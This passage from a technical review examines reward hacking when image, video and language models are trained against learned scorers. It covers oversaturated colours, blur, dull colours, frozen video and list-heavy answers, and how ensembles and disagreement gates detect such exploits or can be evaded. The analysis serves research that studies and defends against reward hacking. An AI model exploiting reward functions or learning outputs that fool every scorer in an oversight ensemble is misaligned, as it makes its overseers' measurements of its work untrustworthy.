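For the 1B model, training on each reward improved every measure, including realism. If GPT-4o's rating is taken as the true reward, none of these runs counts as reward hacking under the definition that compares the trained policy with its starting point. This is hard to reconcile with the claim of pervasive hacking, which rests mainly on the scores tracked during training and on inspecting the pictures. Those scores are also doubtful evidence of falling quality, since a lower HPS score after training on the detector may only mean that the pictures became less colourful.

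The 7B model trained on HPS is a much clearer case of reward hacking. Its pictures became prettier but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. With 1,000 prompts, the small fall in the overall score could be due to chance, but the fall in realism is too large for that. Training on the detector left the overall score unchanged and lowered realism a little, which is hacking only in the looser sense. ORM and the two-scorer reward improved all three measures.

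The two model sizes may have given different results because the 1B model started from much worse pictures, so even a crude scorer could help it improve. The 7B model had less to gain before its pictures began to lose realism as they became more colourful. No experiment tested this explanation.

A second outside test, LMM4LMM, uses two fine-tuned VLMs to rate how pictures look and how well they match their prompts. Its results followed the same pattern, with all four rewards raising both ratings of the 1B model and only HPS lowering either rating of the 7B model.

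Training on both scorers together gave a higher overall WISE score than training on either alone, at both model sizes. For the 7B model, HPS alone lowered the score from its starting point and the detector alone left it unchanged, but the two together raised it by 0.048. This is probably because each scorer penalises some flaws that the other doesn't. The detector lowers the reward when a dramatic scene is missing an object, and HPS lowers it when a scene has the right objects but looks plain.

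Hong and colleagues don't say which saved version of the HPS-trained model they tested on WISE. It probably came from before the collapse, since a collapsed model would be unlikely to score this well. The untrained model's score also depends heavily on the set-up. Jiang and colleagues list the untrained 7B model at 0.35 on the same benchmark, rather than 0.469, and that gap is larger than any improvement from training in the table for that size, so scores can only be safely compared within one set of tests.

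### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues' remedy is another scorer, ArtifactReward, which looks specifically for visible flaws. It consists of a frozen VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a carefully chosen instruction. Given a picture, the model answers whether it contains unrealistic flaws, and the reward comes from the probabilities of the two answers:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\log p_{\text{yes}} - \log p_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

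If "yes" has a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0.75.

An automatic search found the instruction, using about 200 labelled pictures. It started from the question "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" In each round, the search collects pictures that the current instruction gets wrong, reflects on the errors and writes new versions of the instruction. It scores every version by

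$$y \log p_{\text{yes}} + (1 - y) \log(1 - p_{\text{yes}})$$

where $y$ is 1 for a flawed picture and 0 for a clean one, and $p_{\text{yes}}$ is the probability of "yes" after rescaling so that the two answers add up to 1. The best few versions go on to the next round. One resulting instruction mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic or surreal effects.

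On the 202 pairs, ArtifactReward rated the clean picture higher 161 times, tied twice and was wrong 39 times, for an accuracy of 80%. ImageReward, the next best, reached 68%, but the comparison may not be fair. The paper never states that the test pairs were separate from the pictures used in the search, and the search procedure has no step for checking an instruction on new pictures. If the two sets overlap, the 80% is probably too high. The search could change only a short instruction, though, which limits how closely it could fit particular pictures.

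Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward is a better test, because GPT-4o did the judging, on different prompts. The table shows how two WISE measures changed when Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each reward. The last row is for Jiang and colleagues' mix, which includes HPS and Grounding DINO.

| Original reward | 1B realism | 1B aesthetics | 7B realism | 7B aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
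| HPS | +0.125 | −0.065 | +0.186 | −0.072 |
| Grounding DINO | +0.145 | +0.067 | +0.113 | +0.003 |
| ORM | +0.085 | +0.004 | +0.056 | −0.014 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | +0.096 | −0.075 | +0.077 | −0.088 |
| Jiang and colleagues' mix | +0.064 | −0.048 | +0.053 | −0.073 |

Realism rose in all ten cases. Aesthetics fell clearly only where HPS was part of the reward. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to less exaggerated colour, which seems right. Adding a scorer may also have reduced the influence of HPS, and a run with an unrelated extra scorer would have shown how much of the effect came from that. Every version still had better aesthetics than the untrained model of its size, except the 7B model trained on Grounding DINO, which was slightly worse.

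The overall WISE score also rose in all ten cases, but aesthetics makes up only a tenth of it. For the 7B model trained on HPS and Grounding DINO, the score rose by just 0.006, and it would have fallen by 0.004 if the three measures had equal weights. The same model's rating for looks on LMM4LMM went down slightly. Whether ArtifactReward improves a reward that already combines scorers therefore depends on how much realism matters compared with attractiveness.

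The largest gains came on a third test, EvalAlign, which rates how faithful pictures are to reality. According to the paper's supplement, Hong and colleagues found that ordinary training barely moved this rating. For the 7B model it was 0.869 before training, 0.854 after training on HPS and 1.068 with ArtifactReward added. The small changes from ordinary training again suggest that the flaws sat in a blind spot and were not something the policy had learned to produce. (The supplement gives identical 7B figures for Grounding DINO and for its combination with HPS, possibly by mistake.)

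All three tests use VLMs or similar models as judges, and Hong and colleagues did not ask people to compare the trained models. ArtifactReward is also a frozen scorer with its own errors, so a policy could learn to exploit it in a longer run. Its instruction is easy to rewrite when new flaws appear, but ArtifactReward stayed fixed in these experiments, unlike judges that researchers retrain as the policy changes.

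### Unrequested people and animation

Training with a different kind of preference scorer gave the model different habits. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a scorer from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons. It scores the generator's compressed version of the image instead of the finished pixels, so training takes less computation. They used it as the reward in a faster version of Flow-GRPO and kept PickScore out of training as a check.

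At first the reward and PickScore rose together. Later PickScore levelled off or fell, while the reward fluctuated or plateaued. By step 780, the generator sometimes added people that the prompt had not mentioned. It also drifted towards an anime or illustrated style when the prompt did not ask for a photograph. Liu and colleagues noticed that their scorer tended to give higher scores to pictures with people, which would explain the added people.

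These shortcuts are easy to recognise, like the saturated colours under HPS. The malformed tennis rackets are a different problem, because fixing one would often leave the score unchanged or could raise or lower it. Liu and colleagues show examples but don't quantify how often the two behaviours appeared.

They found that a KL penalty and tighter clipping delayed these habits. They also noticed that their scorer can rate an attractive picture with a small mismatch above a plainer one that follows the prompt exactly. They recommend pairing it with a scorer that measures how well the picture matches the prompt. The Janus-Pro results support that advice, but such a scorer would probably do little about unrequested people who fit the scene. Jiang and colleagues' detector reward, for example, checks for the objects in the prompt and usually ignores anything else in the picture.

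## Depth and geometry estimators as judges of images and video

A depth estimator, which predicts a distance for each pixel, can judge whether a picture follows a given layout or whether objects in a video keep their shape as the camera moves. A preference scorer mostly doesn't measure these things. To judge a layout, the reward compares the estimated depth with a target map. A video usually has no target map, so the reward checks whether its frames agree with one another.

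### Matching a target depth map

ControlNet is an add-on for image generators that takes a control image, such as a depth map, alongside the prompt. The generator often strays from the map. To make it follow the map more closely, *ControlNet++* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) runs a frozen depth estimator, DPT-Hybrid, on the generated picture and penalises the mean squared difference between the estimated depth and the map. Training backpropagates through the estimator, as DRaFT does through a preference scorer.

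Storing the gradients for a full 50-step generation would take about 340 GB of memory, so they used a shortcut. They take a training picture that already matches the map, add noise to get $x_t$, and have the generator guess the clean picture in one step:

$$x_0' = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's prediction of the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. The guess is accurate when there is little noise. Under heavy noise, many pictures are possible, and a generator trained on squared error predicts roughly their blurry average. Li and colleagues therefore applied the reward only to the last 200 of the 1,000 denoising steps. They also kept the ordinary training objective, because the depth reward and similar consistency rewards severely distorted the pictures when used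 alone.

The root mean squared error (RMSE) between requested and estimated depth fell from 35.90 to 28.32, and FID improved from 17.76 to 16.66. Li and colleagues measured the depth error with a stronger estimator, DPT-Large, to tell real gains from mere agreement with the reward model. This is a sensible precaution, but the two models are from the same family and may share errors.

They also tested how good the judge has to be, using as judges three segmentation models, which label each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. A separate, stronger model scored how well the pictures matched the requested regions, out of 100. Training with the best judge raised this score from 32.55 to 43.64, but training with the weakest lowered it slightly, to 31.96.

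### Extending the reward to noisier steps

The layout of a picture forms early in denoising, so a reward confined to the last steps arrives late. Konovalova, Idrisov and colleagues (2025), in *Heeding the Inner Voice*, measured what happens when the depth reward also covers earlier, noisier steps. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with DPT-Large as the evaluator:

| Steps with the depth reward | Depth error (RMSE) | FID |
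|---|---|---|
| None | 33.95 | 18.61 |
| Last 200 | 29.66 | 18.51 |
| Last 400 | 27.63 | 18.59 |
| Last 920 | 25.70 | 22.43 |

Depth accuracy improved up to 400 steps without worsening FID. Small artefacts appeared at 600 steps, and at 920 the pictures had stray lines and irregular edges.

Konovalova and colleagues trace the damage to the one-step guesses, which from about 400 steps on become too blurry for DPT to handle. The estimator relies on cues such as outlines and texture, which heavy blur removes, so its depth maps become unreliable and training pushes the generator to correct errors that may not exist.

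This explains the artefacts but not why the depth error kept falling. Unreliable feedback should have made the finished pictures match their maps less closely, yet the run with the worst pictures had the best depth score. Perhaps the stray lines and edges made depth easier for DPT to estimate, but nobody checked that run's pictures with an unrelated estimator.

Konovalova and colleagues did run such a test on a larger generator, FLUX. Their own method adds a small network, or probe, that reads depth from the generator's internal features, which carry usable information about layout even under heavy noise. They measured the same pictures with DPT-Large and with Depth Anything V2, an estimator that played no part in training or model selection:

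| Training on FLUX | Error, DPT-Large | Error, Depth Anything V2 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33.1 | 33.9 | 16.0 |
| Depth reward | 29.2 | 32.4 | 23.6 |
| Probe | 32.1 | 28.9 | 15.8 |
| Both | 27.9 | 31.5 | 22.5 |

The depth reward's gain was 3.9 when measured with DPT-Large but only 1.5 with the unrelated estimator. Adding the reward to the probe improved the DPT-Large result by 4.2 and worsened the Depth Anything result by 2.6. Much of the reward's apparent gain on FLUX therefore seems to be specific to DPT. FID also rose sharply, even though the reward was applied only in the last 200 steps.

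The probe complicates this reading because it also learned from DPT's depth maps, yet its gain was five times larger when measured with Depth Anything than with DPT. The two estimators' outputs evidently differ on these pictures for reasons largely unrelated to which one supplied the reward.

### Checking a video against itself

If a video shows a solid, unmoving scene, the depth of a point in one frame determines where that point should appear in every other frame. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, turn this into a reward using VGGT, a network that predicts depth and camera positions from a set of frames. Take a pixel $(u, v)$ in frame $i$ with estimated depth $d$. Its position in the scene is

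$$X = R_i^{-1}\left(d\, K_i^{-1} [u, v, 1]^\top - t_i\right)$$

where $K_i$ describes the lens, and $R_i$ and $t_i$ describe the camera's direction and position. Projecting $X$ into frame $j$ gives the pixel $\hat p$ where the point should appear:

$$[\hat p, 1]^\top = \frac{1}{Z}\, K_j \left(R_j X + t_j\right)$$

where $Z$ is the point's distance in front of the second camera. A tracking network follows the same point through the video and finds it at $p$. The reprojection error is the average distance between the two positions over all valid combinations $\mathcal{V}$ of points and frames:

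$$E = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|} \sum_{\mathcal{V}} \lVert \hat p - p \rVert$$

Suppose the lens has a focal length of 500 pixels and the camera slides 0.1 metres to the right. A point 5 metres away should then move 500 × 0.1 / 5 = 10 pixels to the left. If the tracker measures a shift of 14 pixels, the error is 4 pixels.

Every quantity here is estimated from the generated video. The error measures whether the estimates agree, and a policy can make them agree without producing a better scene.

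### How LoGo made videos consistent but dull

*Logo* (Ma, Sharma and colleagues, October 2026) gives the clearest account of such an exploit. The researchers trained video models that take a starting picture and a camera path and generate up to 400 frames along it. In clips this long, doors change shape and furniture appears from nowhere. A single score for the whole video barely changes if one door is faulty and everything else is sound.

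Their method, LoGo, therefore scores each part of the scene separately. VGGT converts selected frames into a cloud of points in space, which the method divides into small cubes, typically about 3,000 for a 240-frame video. It then projects the cloud back into each frame and compares it with what the frame shows. The error of cube $i$ is

$$e_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|} \sum_{S_i} \left[ \alpha\, \lVert \text{colour}_{\text{proj}} - \text{colour}_{\text{frame}} \rVert^2 + (1 - \alpha)\, \lvert \text{depth}_{\text{proj}} - \text{depth}_{\text{frame}} \rvert \right]$$

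where $S_i$ is the set of pixels that fall in the cube and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5.

Training on this local reward made the videos more consistent, but also softer and less colourful. HPSv3's quality score dropped over the run. Ma and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, because smoother edges lower the depth error and greyer colours lower the colour error.

From the formula, the colour term appears easier to exploit than the depth term. If every colour moves 20% closer to grey, every colour difference shrinks to 0.8 of its size and the squared error to 0.64. Blur also lowers the squared error. If a sharp edge is one pixel out of place, one pixel has the full error. Spreading the edge evenly over ten pixels gives each a tenth of that error, so the squares add up to a tenth of the original total. The depth term uses absolute differences, so blurring a simple edge leaves the total unchanged,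 although blurring away thin objects could still lower it. Ma and colleagues reduced the colour weight to 0.3 for Lyra2, one of their three models, specifically to limit reward hacking.

Their main remedy has two parts. One is to blend the local reward with a global one, based on the average error over the whole video:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar e_i - e_i}{Z_{\text{local}}}, -1, 1\right) + \frac{1}{4}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar e_{\text{global}} - e_{\text{global}}}{Z_{\text{global}}}, -1, 1\right)$$

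The bars mark averages over the group of videos, and each $Z$ sets the scale. If a cube is much better than its counterparts in a video that is average overall, its reward is 0.75. Training also alternates between rewards, using this blend for some steps, HPSv3 for others, and how accurately the video follows the camera path for the rest.

They added these parts one at a time to the model Lingbot2 and tested each version on TrajectoryBench, their own set of 2,000 camera paths. Consistency is a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, and higher values mean the frames match their reprojections better. Epipolar error measures how well matched points fit the geometry of a moving camera, without comparing colours. VideoReward is a video preference scorer that was not used in training.

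| Training | Consistency, VGGT | Consistency, Depth Anything V3 | Epipolar error | HPSv3 | VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 16.0 | 1.507 | 5.09 | 0.21 |
| Local reward | 19.2 | 18.2 | 1.078 | 4.47 | 0.32 |
| With alternation | 19.2 | 18.3 | 1.072 | 4.94 | 0.38 |
| With alternation and global reward | 19.0 | 18.2 | 1.111 | 5.18 | 0.37 |

The full method restored the HPSv3 score and lowered consistency by only 0.2 dB. But HPSv3 was one of its training rewards, so the recovery is weak evidence that the pictures improved. VideoReward is more independent, but its score rose even when training used the local reward alone, so the score apparently did not reflect the dullness.

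Ma and colleagues found that the global reward largely preserved quality, but it is less clear why. Greyer colours also lower the global error, which averages the same kind of differences. They compare the local reward's problem to the way dense rewards can cause hacking in language models. The global reward also improved consistency less, so weaker optimisation may partly explain why it preserved quality.

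### Whether the gain depends on the estimator

LoGo trained its policy on VGGT's estimates. The full method raised consistency from 16.9 to 19.0 dB under VGGT and by a similar amount, from 16.0 to 18.2 dB, under Depth Anything V3. The gains under the two estimators also matched on the other models, at 1.2 dB for UniWorld and 1.3 dB for Lyra2. This is good evidence that the gain was not specific to VGGT, because consistency should have risen much less under Depth Anything V3 if the policy had learned patterns that affect only VGGT.

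The test can't rule out patterns that mislead both estimators. It also can't rule out gains from duller colours, because both consistency measures include colour. Moving every colour 20% closer to grey, with the geometry unchanged, would raise a purely colour-based ratio by 1.9 dB under any estimator, which is nearly the whole gain on Lingbot2.

Grey colours probably explain little of LoGo's final result, however. The epipolar error fell by 26%, and the gain remained when training restored the HPSv3 score. If grey colours had produced most of the gain, restoring the colour should have reduced it by far more than 0.2 dB.

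One of the comparison runs looks more suspicious. Ma and colleagues adapted World-R1, another 2026 method, whose reward comes from a VLM's feedback on a 3D reconstruction of the video. On UniWorld, all three consistency measures that include colour rose by 0.3 to 0.7 dB. But the epipolar error and a measure based on depth alone both got worse, the former going from 1.260 to 1.401, and VideoReward's quality score fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Duller videos could produce this pattern, although Ma and colleagues don't discuss it. World-R1 didn't damage the other two models in this way.

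The result also differs from the one on FLUX, where less than half of the gain remained when measured with an unrelated estimator. The FLUX run used the estimator's gradient, while LoGo's main runs used only scores. This could explain the difference, since training on a gradient is more likely to produce patterns specific to one network, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

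### Videos that move less

A video model can exploit a reprojection reward by generating a frozen clip. If the camera doesn't move, every point should reappear at the same pixel, whatever its depth, so a frozen clip has a reprojection error of zero. LoGo partly prevents this, since a motionless video would fail to follow the requested camera path, but most text-to-video models aren't given a path.

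In *GeoFlow*, Ackermann, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained the video model Wan2.1-1.3B with Flow-GRPO. Half of their reward checks depth and compares the motion between frames with the motion a rigid scene would produce. The other half shifts each frame along the observed motion and compares its DINO features with those of the next frame, so that moving objects keep their appearance. A still video gets the maximum score on both halves.

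Average motion between frames fell from 6.9 to 2.6 pixels. Training on each half separately shows where the loss came from (lower is better for the two error measures, MEt3R and Sampson error):

| Reward | MEt3R | Sampson error | Motion (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.21 | 5.45 | 6.9 |
| Geometry half | 6.79 | 3.83 | 5.8 |
| DINO half | 4.28 | 2.35 | 1.9 |
| Both | 4.59 | 2.71 | 2.6 |

The DINO half removed most of the motion. The geometry half removed little, probably because it divides its motion error by the amount of motion, a correction the DINO half lacks. If the observed motion is 6 pixels and the rigid motion is 4, the error is 2 / (6 + 4 + 1.5) = 0.17. At half the speed it is 1 / (3 + 2 + 1.5) = 0.15, so slowing down reduces the error only slightly.

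The version with the least motion also had the lowest errors, so these measures can't distinguish a coherent moving scene from one that hardly moves.

Ackermann and colleagues argue that much of the lost motion was drifting textures and wobbling backgrounds in the original model's videos. When they asked Gemini 3.0-Flash to rate how dynamic the videos were while ignoring such artefacts, the trained model scored higher than the original on all four groups of prompts. For simple prompts with moving subjects, the rating rose from 6.0 to 6.5 out of 10. This result makes outright freezing unlikely, but it depends on one VLM's ability to separate motion from artefacts. They concede that consistency does trade off against motion at extreme levels of consistency. With a different geometry model in the reward, errors fell further and motion dropped to 1.8 pixels.

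Other geometry rewards also reduce motion, though by less. In *VGGRPO*, An, Kupyn and colleagues (2026) compared three of them on Wan2.2-5B, using a score based on the amount of motion. The score fell from 0.869 to 0.760 with Epipolar-DPO, to 0.765 with VideoGPA and to 0.842 with their own method, VGGRPO. They attribute VGGRPO's small drop to a steadier camera, since the original model's camera often shakes. On a smaller model, ordinary fine-tuning on real videos reduced the score about as much as Epipolar-DPO and VideoGPA did, so the geometry rewards may not be the only cause.

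VGGRPO may also miss some distortions. To allow for moving objects, its reconstruction leaves out any region that the geometry model classifies as moving. A wall that warps enough to be classified as moving could therefore escape part of the check. An and colleagues report no such exploit.

To prevent collapse into still videos, Yin and colleagues add a term to the training loss that penalises videos with little change over time, and another that penalises abrupt changes. Their reward also compares positions instead of colours, so making pictures greyer does not directly raise it.

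In *Wan-R1*, a VLM judged generated videos of routes through mazes and rewarded confident movement along wrong paths. This shortcut is easy to spot by checking the route against the maze. A reprojection reward would not help, because a video of a wrong route can still be consistent from frame to frame.

### No demonstrated adversarial patterns

None of these experiments shows a policy learning a true adversarial pattern against a depth or geometry model. They document only visible exploits, namely blur, dull colours, reduced motion and the stray lines from ControlNet-style training. The FLUX result comes closest, because much of the gain disappeared under another estimator, but nobody isolated a pattern that caused it.

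Geometry models are fragile enough to make such patterns plausible. An and colleagues added random noise to the compressed codes of 50 real videos and then decoded them. The frames looked almost unchanged, but the geometry model's estimates of camera position quickly became less accurate. They had also trained a version of the model to read the codes directly, partly on generated videos, and this version stayed much more stable.

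That noise only made the estimates worse, whereas a policy needs a pattern that raises its reward. If the reward uses a target map, the pattern has to push the estimate towards the depths in that map. If it uses reprojection, the false depths have to agree across frames as the camera moves. Both are harder than the deliberate attacks on depth models described earlier, which only had to make the estimate wrong.

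A direct test would be to add a little noise to the trained model's videos, or compress them slightly, and recalculate the reward. If the reward depended on a faint pattern, it should fall much further than it does for real footage treated the same way.

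## Using disagreement among scorers to catch exploits

An ensemble is a group of scorers that rate the same output. If a policy finds a trick that works on one scorer, the others may still give the output a low score, and a program can flag that disagreement as a warning without human review. Much of the evidence comes from language models, where a reward model rates a written answer similarly to how a preference scorer rates a picture.

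### Average, minimum and disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of $k$ scorers into one reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

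Averaging the scores reduces the effect of one scorer overrating an answer, and taking the minimum removes it completely as long as at least one scorer doesn't overrate the answer. The last formula subtracts the variance of the scores, so answers get a lower reward when the scorers disagree.

Suppose five scorers all give an honest answer 0.7, while a trick answer gets 2.0 from one scorer and 0.5 from the other four. The trick answer's average is 0.8, so averaging still ranks it higher. Its minimum is 0.5, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ its variance-penalised score is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.62, so both cautious rules rank the honest answer higher. However, under either rule, one scorer that wrongly gives a good answer a low score can make it lose to a worse one.

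### The language-model experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion weights in place of people, both to label the comparisons that trained the smaller reward models and to judge the final results. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each ensemble had five of these smaller models, trained on the same data from different random seeds.

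One test generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score from an ensemble of reward models. Compared with using a single reward model, this improved the quality of the chosen answer by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, searching through more answers eventually made the chosen answer worse if the scores were averaged, but not if the test used the lowest score or penalized variance among the scores.

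The two cautious rules worked less well in reinforcement learning, where they reduced the decline in quality but stopped it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping the decline required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and came to a less hopeful conclusion. To find out where reward models' errors come from, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

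The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On summaries of Reddit posts, models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their ratings diverged when Eisenstein and colleagues used one model to pick the best of many summaries and the others to rate that summary. Models fine-tuned from a different pretrained copy than the selecting model rated it much lower than models fine-tuned from the same copy. Reward models with a shared base therefore share errors, even if their fine-tuning differed.

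When a single reward model chose the summary, a larger reward model preferred it to one from the starting model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% when the choice was based on the average score of five reward models with a shared base, and to 90% when the five had different bases. Cautious rules for combining scores had little advantage here. Averaging was usually best or nearly best, and taking the minimum generally did worse.

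Eisenstein and colleagues also found five habits that even the more varied ensembles failed to prevent. An assistant trained for helpfulness wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement to detect. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about close calls but can all be wrong in the same direction on outputs far from their training data.

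### When disagreement is informative

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten small scoring heads on one language model, trained them on the same data, and found that they still disagreed meaningfully about the same answers. Sharing a base model therefore leaves some usable disagreement, and this design takes little more compute than a single reward model. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), earlier comparisons found that ensembles of LoRA adapters resist reward hacking better than ensembles of separate heads.

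How well disagreement between scorers predicts quality can depend on where the answers come from. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models from different seeds and measured how the gap between their scores correlated with answer quality. The correlation was practically zero (−0.05) for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers from a policy trained to widen the gap.

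Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalising disagreement everywhere adds noise to training, but that very high disagreement is a useful warning sign. This supports using a gate that leaves most outputs alone and acts only on the extreme cases. The −0.70 correlation may slightly overstate how well the method works. Their gap subtracts a multiple of the second model's score, so part of the correlation could come from that model's ordinary ability to recognise a bad answer.

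Training a policy can also change how much scorers disagree. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trained a pair of policies to produce comparisons that divide an ensemble. On new prompts, 33.7% of their comparisons exceeded a disagreement threshold that 10% of the original policies' comparisons had exceeded. A policy penalized when scorers disagree could presumably learn to produce outputs that all the scorers overrate.

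### How GARDO chooses which pictures to penalise

He and colleagues built a gate of this kind for image generators. Their method, GARDO, optimises a single scorer and uses two others, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, only to decide which pictures need a KL penalty. The three scores have different scales, so GARDO converts each into a win rate $w$, the share of pictures in the batch that score lower. The uncertainty of a picture $x$ is

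$$U(x) = w\big(\tilde R(x)\big) - \frac{1}{2}\Big[w\big(\hat R_1(x)\big) + w\big(\hat R_2(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\tilde R$ is the reward in training and $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the other two scorers.

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on the trained reward | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Win rates on the other two | 0.20 and 0.30 | 0.75 and 0.65 |
| Average of the other two | 0.25 | 0.70 |
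| Uncertainty | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Outcome in a typical batch | penalty | no penalty |

GARDO penalises the pictures with the highest uncertainty and adjusts the percentage it penalises as training goes on. It starts at 10%, which is two or three pictures in a group of 24. If the average uncertainty rises above its level in every one of the last 20 rounds, the percentage grows by a tenth of its value. If the average falls below all of them, the percentage shrinks by a tenth.

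The formula is one-sided. If the other two scorers rank a picture higher than the trained reward does, its uncertainty is negative and it will rarely be among the top 10%. This makes sense, since an error in the reward isn't inflating that picture's score.

A picture that triggers the gate keeps its advantage, so the update still reinforces it. GARDO counters this only with a KL penalty ($\beta = 0.04$) that pulls the model towards the reference model. It applies the penalty only to these pictures, on the reasoning that penalizing a picture whose reward is accurate merely slows learning.

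### The moving reference, the diversity term and the standard deviation

GARDO also replaces the reference model in its KL penalty with a copy of the current policy whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 gradient steps at the latest. With a fixed reference, the KL term grows as the policy improves and can dominate the update.

This gives up much of what a KL penalty normally provides. If every stage between two resets reached its exact optimum, with the penalty on all pictures, each one would multiply a picture's probability by $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$ again, and after $n$ stages the policy would be

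$$\pi_n(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{n \tilde R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

which is the optimum for a single run with a penalty of $\beta/n$. Twenty resets would turn 0.04 into 0.002. Real stages stop far short of the optimum, but the direction is right: a moving reference limits how fast the policy moves and puts no limit on how far it gets. GARDO depends on the gate to keep the route safe.

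The diversity term addresses another symptom, the tendency of trained generators to make nearly the same picture every time. GARDO describes each picture by its features in DINOv3, a newer version of DINO, and measures the cosine distance $d_i$ to the most similar picture in the group. It then multiplies the advantage by that distance, but only if the advantage is positive:

$$A_i' = \begin{cases} A_i\, d_i & \text{if } A_i > 0 \\ A_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

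An advantage of 1.2 becomes 0.36 for a picture at distance 0.3 and 0.06 for a near-duplicate at distance 0.05. A bad picture gains nothing by being unusual. Distances between pictures of one prompt are usually well below 1, so taken literally the formula shrinks all the positive advantages, those of near-duplicates most, although He and colleagues describe it as amplifying the advantages of varied pictures.

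He et al. also tried computing advantages without dividing by the standard deviation. For the four HPS scores between 0.28 and 0.31 in the earlier example, the advantages then range from −0.015 to +0.015 instead of −1.34 to +1.34. A group with large score differences still produces a large update.

### Results on text and composition

He et al. tested GARDO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO's text-reading reward and its GenEval reward for composition. When a prompt specifies a position or colour, the composition reward gives partial credit for the right number of objects and the rest for the right position or colour. Neither reward measures anything else in the picture, so a blurred background doesn't lower the score. Plain training produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds and ripples along the edges.

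The text runs in the table took 600 steps and the composition runs took 2,000. "Task" is accuracy on the trained task, and "no std" means no division by the standard deviation.

| Training | Task | HPSv3 | PickScore | CLIPScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text:** none | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| Plain GRPO | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 27.9 | 4.67 | 0.61 | 18.15 |
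| No std | 0.92 | 8.32 | 22.05 | 28.0 | 4.88 | 0.68 | 19.37 |
| No std, KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 28.6 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 5.03 | 0.87 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 5.07 | 0.92 | 21.60 |
| **Composition:** none | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| Plain GRPO | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 15.60 |
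| No std | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 28.5 | 4.91 | 0.79 | 15.91 |
| No std, KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 28.6 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 24.95 |

He and colleagues list all five quality metrics as unseen, but GARDO uses two of them, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, to select which pictures to penalise. Only HPSv3, PickScore and CLIPScore are held out. The diversity score isn't independent either, because it uses the same DINOv3 features as GARDO's diversity term.

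On the text task, the model trained with GARDO learned the task almost as well as with plain training, and its held-out scores, HPSv3 and PickScore, stayed at the untrained model's level. In a longer run of 1,400 steps, accuracy rose to 0.96 and HPSv3 slipped to 9.51.

The composition result is weaker. Training with GARDO recovered most of the HPSv3 score that plain training lost, but the trained model finished below the untrained model on HPSv3 and slightly below it on PickScore, while its scores from both gating scorers rose. If we treat HPSv3 as a stand-in for the true reward, this run still counts as mild reward hacking.

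Removing the division by the standard deviation raised HPSv3 by only about 0.2 on both tasks. The diversity term raised it by 0.53 on text and 0.66 on composition.

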